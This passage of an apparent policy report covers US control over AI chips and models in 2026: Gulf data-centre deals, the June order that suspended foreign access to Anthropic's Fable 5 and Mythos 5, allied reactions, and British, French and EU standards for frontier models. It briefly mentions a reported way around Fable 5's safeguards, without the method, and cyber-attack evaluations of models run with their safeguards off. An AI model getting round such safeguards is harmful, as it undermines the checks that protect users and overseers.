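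Much less is in place. By the end of August 2026, AMD chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The 14 MW of Nvidia Blackwell chips are due by the end of 2026, and 70 MW of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips should start arriving in mid-2027. The Nvidia order totals about 27,000 chips and 84 MW, or roughly 5% of the 2027 target. Humain has set aside 50 MW of it for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At a separate site in Neom, on the Red Sea, the first 100 MW is under construction, and the cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to take half of it.

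Washington treats Saudi Arabia more cautiously than the UAE. Humain still depends on a licence that American officials can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park says the licence "may be ephemeral". It counts chips in GB300 equivalents, and a Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300, so Humain may need another approval to receive the larger part of its order. Park attributes the difference in treatment partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to the American export control officer there, who makes it easier for Washington to check Emirati compliance.

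### What the Gulf's own models can replace

Both states have trained models as well as bought chips. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud and released it in 2023, when it was one of the largest open-weight models. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California with chips from the American company Cerebras. Humain's chatbot uses ALLaM, an Arabic model that began at the Saudi government's data and AI authority.

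These models give the two governments some protection, because nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a ministry has downloaded, and the chips to run it are already in the country. But training a successor takes new chips, which need American approval whether they come from Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm.

ADNOC has its own 70-billion-parameter model, ENERGYai, which draws on more than 50 years of the company's data. It still signed a partnership with OpenAI and G42 on 2 November 2026 to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The partnership was one of four agreements OpenAI made with Abu Dhabi organisations at about that time. If a well-funded state company with its own model still wants an American one for its most demanding work, the domestic model is at best a partial substitute.

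G42 also wants access to other developers' strong open-weight models. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and Peng Xiao called frontier open models "essential" (Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Such models would reduce G42's dependence on any one American developer, but not on American chips. Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, presents G42's plan to put an AI supercomputer in India as a challenge to the big American companies, but the plan relies on chips from Cerebras, which is also American.

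### Ties with China that remain

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to Reuters, but two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China. Park notes that Washington has given no blanket approval to Emirati companies. Chinese AI has also returned to the UAE in a form that export controls do not cover. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight Alibaba model. South Korea, by contrast, dropped Naver from its national contest for using Alibaba components.

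Saudi Arabia has kept more visible links to China than the UAE has. Huawei has run a cloud service in the kingdom since September 2023, and the service was still operating when Washington approved Humain's chips. Members of Congress have raised concerns about both countries' links to China, but the US government has never said publicly that these links explain why the UAE gets better terms.

The United States has got the UAE and Saudi Arabia to separate their work with American chips from their business with China. G42 and Humain must protect the chips from Chinese companies, while other parts of each state continue to do business with those companies. This suits the Gulf governments, and the US government has so far accepted it.

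### Dependence or bargaining power

On one reading, every new data centre ties the UAE and Saudi Arabia more closely to Washington by giving them more to lose, as with the ally in the earlier worked example. The April 2027 deadline makes the dependence explicit. G42 has little prospect of finding an equivalent supplier, because Chinese chipmakers are struggling to make enough advanced chips for their own market.

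By contrast, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks that joining America's computing network will give the Gulf an autonomy "that no single external power can fully gatekeep", thanks to its energy, its capital and open-source models. American companies are also becoming dependent on the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's AI fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing another OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A US president who cut off G42 would hurt Microsoft, which owns part of it, and several other American companies with data centres in the UAE.

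The evidence so far favours the first reading on everything to do with China and chips. The Gulf states have used their influence to get more American technology on easier terms. In two years the UAE went from receiving chips only through companies such as Microsoft to importing them without a licence, and neither Gulf state openly refused an American condition in that time. BIS's stated reasons for the July rule were mostly military and commercial, including Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Military bases and investment appear to have mattered more than the Emirates' own AI capability.

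Personal interests may also have played a part. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether that influenced the chip approvals. If it did, the UAE could lose some of its influence when this administration leaves office. Soliman expects cooperation to survive a change of party control in Congress because both sides have invested so much.

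G42's break with Huawei is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems. G42 made the break before the campus existed, when it was trying to get American chips. The break therefore shows what an ally will give up to gain access, but little about how it will behave once it has two million chips. The Gulf states also had less to lose than the Netherlands or South Korea, because they have no chip exports to China. Washington has not yet publicly demanded anything that would hurt them more, such as an end to Mubadala's investments in China.

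April 2027 will be a better test. If Washington insists on American ownership and the UAE refuses but still receives the chips, Soliman's reading will look much stronger. It would also gain support if either state bought Chinese AI chips in large numbers without losing its American ones, or kept Chinese customers in its data centres despite the November rule. If G42 sells control to an American company, or Humain has to remove Huawei's cloud from its home market to get its next licence, Washington will have gained a say, through the chips, over decisions that the two governments once made themselves.

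## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two AI models

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to turn off its two newest models for everyone within hours. This showed allies how quickly they could lose an American model that they used over the internet.

### Nineteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only a small number of organisations use it to find and repair software weaknesses, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

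The Commerce Department's order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before release |
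| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 named American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the order. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

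American users regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign users did. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking with the US government about access for its Glasswing partners abroad. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies.

### Two accounts of the order

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had also told Anthropic that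 this release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order.

A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The person said that when officials first called, they gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the reported problem was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

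Commerce did not publish its letter, so outsiders cannot settle who was right. Anthropic later added a safeguard against the reported problem, which suggests there was something to fix. Anthropic also says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Some observers suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a separate dispute. But by the end of June, OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

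Neither account mentions any concern about allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had cooperated with Washington by helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain got no exemption, and British users lost the model along with everyone else.

### Why lawyers found the order new

The Commerce Department imposed the restriction through a letter to a single company, as it has done to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

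Mayer Brown calls the result unprecedented. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, as opposed to its weights or source code. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, contrary to advice on remote software that BIS had given in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still had on its website. The bill to give BIS power over remote access had passed only the House of Representatives. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

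In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but says it depends on what Commerce meant to control. In his view, export law fits the model's weights best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its customers. Export law might also cover dangerous answers, because it defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.

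Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model with military uses is the kind of technology they are meant to govern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's powers.

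In November BIS claimed similar authority over computing power that customers rent remotely, in a rule with published terms. But for AI models, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access. An ally that wants to avoid another cut-off therefore has no criteria to meet.

### What allies said

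Legislators and opposition politicians were blunter than most government leaders. Bart Groothuis, the Dutch member of the European Parliament who later criticised the MATCH Act, said Europe needed its own models or would "face digital colonization". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

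France was the exception. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the country "must have its own tools", according to ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", but thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models. He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

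Macron was then hosting the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at Évian. He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. At the leaders' lunch with AI executives on 17 June, however, nobody raised the suspension "head-on", according to Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the participants instead discussed countering China and agreeing on standards for frontier models. The European Union avoided a public fight, though the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

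Macron also explored a way to regain access, through an arrangement that would let "trusted partners" abroad use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). France has Mistral, the strongest AI company in the EU, but it still wanted the American models. Mistral's models lag too far behind to replace them.

### What governments and companies did

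Much of what newspapers presented as a response to the shutdown was already under way.

| Measure | Timing | Link to the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and the Netherlands move public offices off Microsoft systems | Before June | None |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit launches a £500 million investment phase | April | None |
| The European Commission proposes its Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June | None |
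| Macron promises more funding for French AI | 17 June | Direct response, but a promise |
| France decides to replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier | June | The government cited the shutdown |
| The EU publishes an action plan on cybersecurity and AI | 7 July | Addresses the same problem |
| South Korea announces a frontier AI project | October | Officials pointed to the preview of Mythos in April |

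The Commission's package is the largest of these and aims to triple data centre capacity in the EU within five to seven years. It counts on €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not confirmed how it will finance this. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The shutdown gave supporters of stricter rules a better argument, but the proposal cannot have been a reaction to it.

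The French decision on Palantir has the clearest link to the shutdown, though an official who already wanted to drop an American supplier would have found the shutdown a convenient reason. In its action plan, the EU acknowledges that companies outside Europe develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque decisions often determine who can use them, according to Sevenard and Cook (2026) in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. The EU is franker about its dependence than most governments, but acknowledging it does not provide Europe with chips or models.

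Suppliers of open-weight models moved faster than governments. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the order and advertised its "borderless access". The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that "none of this was coincidence". The advertising surely was a response to the order, but large models take longer than a day to train, so at most the order changed when these models were released and how they were marketed.

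Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This growth began in late 2024, before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot explain most of it. OpenRouter's users are also a poor guide to what government ministries do.

Large European companies seem to have changed little. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most of them still put productivity and performance ahead of control over their AI. Raconteur wrote this while the suspension was still in force, too early for a company to have switched suppliers. But in November Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which has its own model, signed up to use OpenAI's. In October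 Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, said that the shutdown had strengthened Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, but it is much harder to find a budget that clearly grew because of it.

### Signing Pax Silica during the suspension

The Netherlands signed Pax Silica while the order was still in force. Germany, Greece and the European Union joined in the same week, according to RANE (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). European governments were promising to work with Washington on AI less than two weeks after it had cut their citizens off from two American models.

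The timing of the EU's decision to join Pax Silica is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks. Paulic reported that member states were due to approve the decision on 8 June, four days before the order. The declaration also leaves the EU free to make its own rules. The Dutch government expected the declaration to bring more investment and high-tech jobs (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The EU joined even though France, the loudest sceptic within the bloc, had described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

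Still, any of these governments could have postponed the ceremony until their citizens regained access, with little harm to themselves. None did, which suggests that the cutoff did not reduce their other cooperation with Washington, at least where cooperating required little sacrifice. This is weaker evidence of how they would respond to more demanding requests. The Dutch government's resistance to the MATCH Act hardened over the following months, but its stated objections concerned ASML and the bill's reach, not the loss of Fable 5.

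The June order also bound an American company and gave allied governments no rule to sign, adopt or enforce. The episode could therefore test adherence only indirectly, by giving allies a reason to resent Washington and showing whether they responded by refusing something else it wanted.

### Running a model and training one

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey offer the most detailed argument about what a country can do to protect itself. They begin with cyber security, where frontier models help both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use these models through stolen or misused accounts, or remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A country that loses access to the best models may therefore have to defend itself with weaker tools than its attackers use.

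They then distinguish training a frontier model from running one. Training is out of reach for almost everyone because the cost keeps rising. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a country that could afford a $1 billion run this year would need about $5.8 billion two years later to keep up.

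Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth as much as it did when the model was new. A determined state can always build last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, but by then its adversaries may be using this year's.

They think most states can afford to run good models themselves, and they give rough costs for what a country without frontier capability could control.

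| What the state would control | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model with extra training for national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing of models, and people who can operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
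| Legal authority over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, not cost-model results, but a check on electricity use supports the first row. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's order in Saudi Arabia, those chips would draw about 150 kilowatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, enough in principle to power about 30 copies of the model. A cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much as Isambard-AI.

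A downloaded model would have kept working in June, but it would have been weaker at the tasks that worried Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". The American and British testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found less difference.

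Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is weaker on where the model and the chips would come from. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones. Reports in July suggested that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it pressed allies to follow, they could lose access to both US models and Chinese open-weight ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights at home and keep enough computing power to use them. Even with imported chips, this would give a government a few years to find an alternative, compared with the few hours that Fable 5 users had.

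### Three objections to the alarm

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls on AI models fail slowly, so a country might spend months or years without the best models. They accept the comparison with US export controls on strong encryption, which collapsed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. Their argument holds for closed models like Fable 5, which nobody outside the company can copy.

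AI progress may also level off, and an older model would then be good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski think it would be unwise to count on this. They point out that in early 2026 the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a British simulated cyberattack as the best ones had eighteen months earlier.

The shutdown may also have been an aberration. It lasted less than three weeks, and American companies have good reason to oppose another one because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support their view, as does the November rule on rented computing power, though less directly. That rule targets China, however, and Washington has not cut off allies in the same way since.

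Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the problem is mainly diplomatic for a country as capable as Britain, which can buy computing power but not a guarantee that American models will stay available. They recommend asking Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Judith Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* goes further and proposes that the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and others use their chokepoints together to bargain for access. Dada also wants American companies to build more data centres in Europe in return for access agreements. The June order would have overridden a company's promise of that kind, so the US government would also need to sign any agreement. The countries that hold chokepoints have also been reluctant to make threats, even over their own exports.

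### Galileo and the free American signal

Europe has already built an expensive alternative to GPS, the satellite navigation system that the US military runs and lets anyone use for free. Until 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. The European Union went on to build its own system, Galileo. China developed one called BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS network. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

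Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that allies will duplicate a service they depend on if one state controls it, because they never fully trust that state's assurances. They think the problem is worse for AI, since private companies control the models and answer to shareholders as well as to their government. Europe built Galileo without Washington ever cutting off its access to GPS, but Washington has already cut off its access to Fable 5.

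Galileo also took 14 years to go from EU approval in 2002 to its first services in 2016. That was acceptable for navigation, because an accurate positioning signal is still useful many years later. A European AI model that took as long to build would be obsolete by the time it was released, so Europe could not simply repeat the project with AI.

Europe still uses GPS alongside Galileo, which Washington could not turn off. Most receivers use both sets of satellites, which makes positioning more accurate and protects users if one system fails. Europe also accommodated American security demands. The Pentagon worried that an enemy could use Galileo's signal in a war, and that American forces could not jam it without jamming their own. In 2004 the EU signed an agreement with the United States and changed the design of the signal to solve the problem.

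## Britain, France and the EU: whose standards for frontier AI?

An ally that wants to adopt American export controls can start from a published list of chips and machines. It has much less to copy from American standards for frontier models, which are mostly voluntary. An ally can cooperate with the American testers, as Britain does, or write its own binding rules, as the EU has done despite American objections. France, which has the EU's strongest developer, tried to weaken the EU's rules in 2023, and in 2026 it led an international declaration on AI safety that the United States did not sign.

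### What the United States asks others to join

The main American testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), checks whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The companies take part voluntarily, and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

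The June 2026 executive order asked developers for access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the order rules out a compulsory licence for new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An ally that wanted to write those tests into its own law could not have done so without seeing them.

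On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board will oversee this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

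On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could meet the December deadline with tests that no other company uses. The accord gives foreign governments nothing to sign, although people in allied countries use the same companies' models and would benefit if the controls work.

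Governments can, however, join the international network of testing institutes, which the United States launched in 2024 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, the EU and others. Members compare testing methods, but the network has no power over developers. It has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

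### How Britain works with the American testers

Britain has few strong models of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. But Britain does have the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test models built by others. In 2024 the institute agreed to work with its American counterpart, and the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

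The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a recent example of their partnership. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July, so governments had an estimate of the danger before the model was due to spread beyond Moonshot's control.

Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on a simulated attack on a company network, as Woodward and Rogoyski noted in their argument about sovereign AI. UK AISI and CAISI also tested how far it could get towards exploiting 41 real weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks.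 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits, but it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

The institutes called the results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from the V8 test alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. The simulated network also had no defenders and included a deliberate way in, so the simulation provides little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

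Britain could test a Chinese model already on sale without Washington's permission, but the comparison depended on running American models with their safeguards switched off. Much of the British institute's usefulness therefore depends on American companies' cooperation. In return, American officials get a second group of skilled testers and a finding about a Chinese model that does not come only from them.

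### The declarations Britain did not sign

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where 61 countries signed a statement calling for AI to be open, inclusive and sustainable, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, and that a spokesman said, "This isn't about the US."

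Some evidence supports this denial. Three days after the summit, the government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", which fits its complaint about the statement. Fear of Washington also did not stop other dependent allies from signing. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Signing had few consequences for them because the statement created no duties, and Britain could presumably have signed just as easily if it had liked the text.

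In September 2026 Britain again did not join an international call, this time one led by Finland for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but not the United States or China. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones said that Britain had "special access" to American models through its institute, which was partly why the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington. Jones nevertheless thought Britain could sign. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was about to meet Trump for the first time, said he would want to assure him that Britain sought a balance between regulation and releasing models without safeguards.

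At the United Nations, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect Britain's critical infrastructure, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The next month Britain renewed a partnership with Canada, which signed the Finnish call. They plan to develop compatible security standards and explore joint evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Britain is therefore willing to do technical work with Canada even though it will not sign the Finnish call itself.

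Burnham now wants to write international standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", under which humans would keep control of AI and independent experts could check developers' work. Burnham is also offering the institute's help to other countries. The proposal goes further than anything Washington has asked its allies to adopt, but the United States belongs to the G20, so Britain can pursue it without joining a group that excludes the United States.

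Jones is a politician outside the government, so this explanation does not prove motive, but it fits the institute's position. British testers have expertise that others want, but they need access to models that American companies control and Washington can restrict, as the June suspension had shown.

### France defends Mistral

In 2023 the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of the large models that other companies build on. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing "un-tested norms" for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, and argued that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself. Mistral, then less than a year old, made much the same case. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the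 company and owned shares in it.

The French position was close to that of the United States, where the White House had just obtained voluntary safety commitments from American companies and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. After negotiators agreed on the act in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

France wanted lighter rules so that a French company could catch up with American ones. It also objected to a Biden administration rule that required American cloud providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their computers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a French government commission saw the rule as an attempt to slow foreign AI, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination, although Washington imposed reporting duties on its own companies too.

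The argument for a European champion soon became harder to make. In February 2024, weeks after the negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the company's growing reliance on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. France's interest in Mistral may make the country more independent of Brussels than of Washington.

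### The EU's binding duties

France got only part of what it wanted in the final act. The act exempts most open-source models from some paperwork, but since August 2025 it has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models.

| Models covered | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training data |
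| Models with "systemic risk" | Also test for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. A California law on frontier models sets a threshold ten times higher, so a European company can face the EU's stricter duties without being at the frontier. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

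A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Days before Mistral signed, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European company heads in asking Brussels to delay the act by two years.

The US government objected well before the duties took effect. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. In April the American mission to the EU criticised the draft code in a letter to the Commission. In August Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries with "discriminatory" digital taxes and rules. The threat did not single out the AI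 Act, but it linked allies' access to American chips to how they regulate American companies, which an ally building data centres would find hard to ignore.

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus package. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. It left the core duties on general-purpose models in place.

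It did, however, weaken the code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission lost the power to make a code apply to every company. Companies can cite following the code as evidence of compliance, but only an official technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for these models. The most detailed requirements therefore bind only the companies that signed.

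The amendment is poor evidence that the EU gave in to American pressure. European companies had themselves asked for a delay, and the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which affect many European manufacturers, but kept the duties that fall mainly on American AI companies. Enforcement may be better evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcing the act against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026.

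### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron held a video conference with about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026): France, Canada, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, as did four non-profit organisations.

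The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public database. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have ways to shut the models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

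None of this is binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

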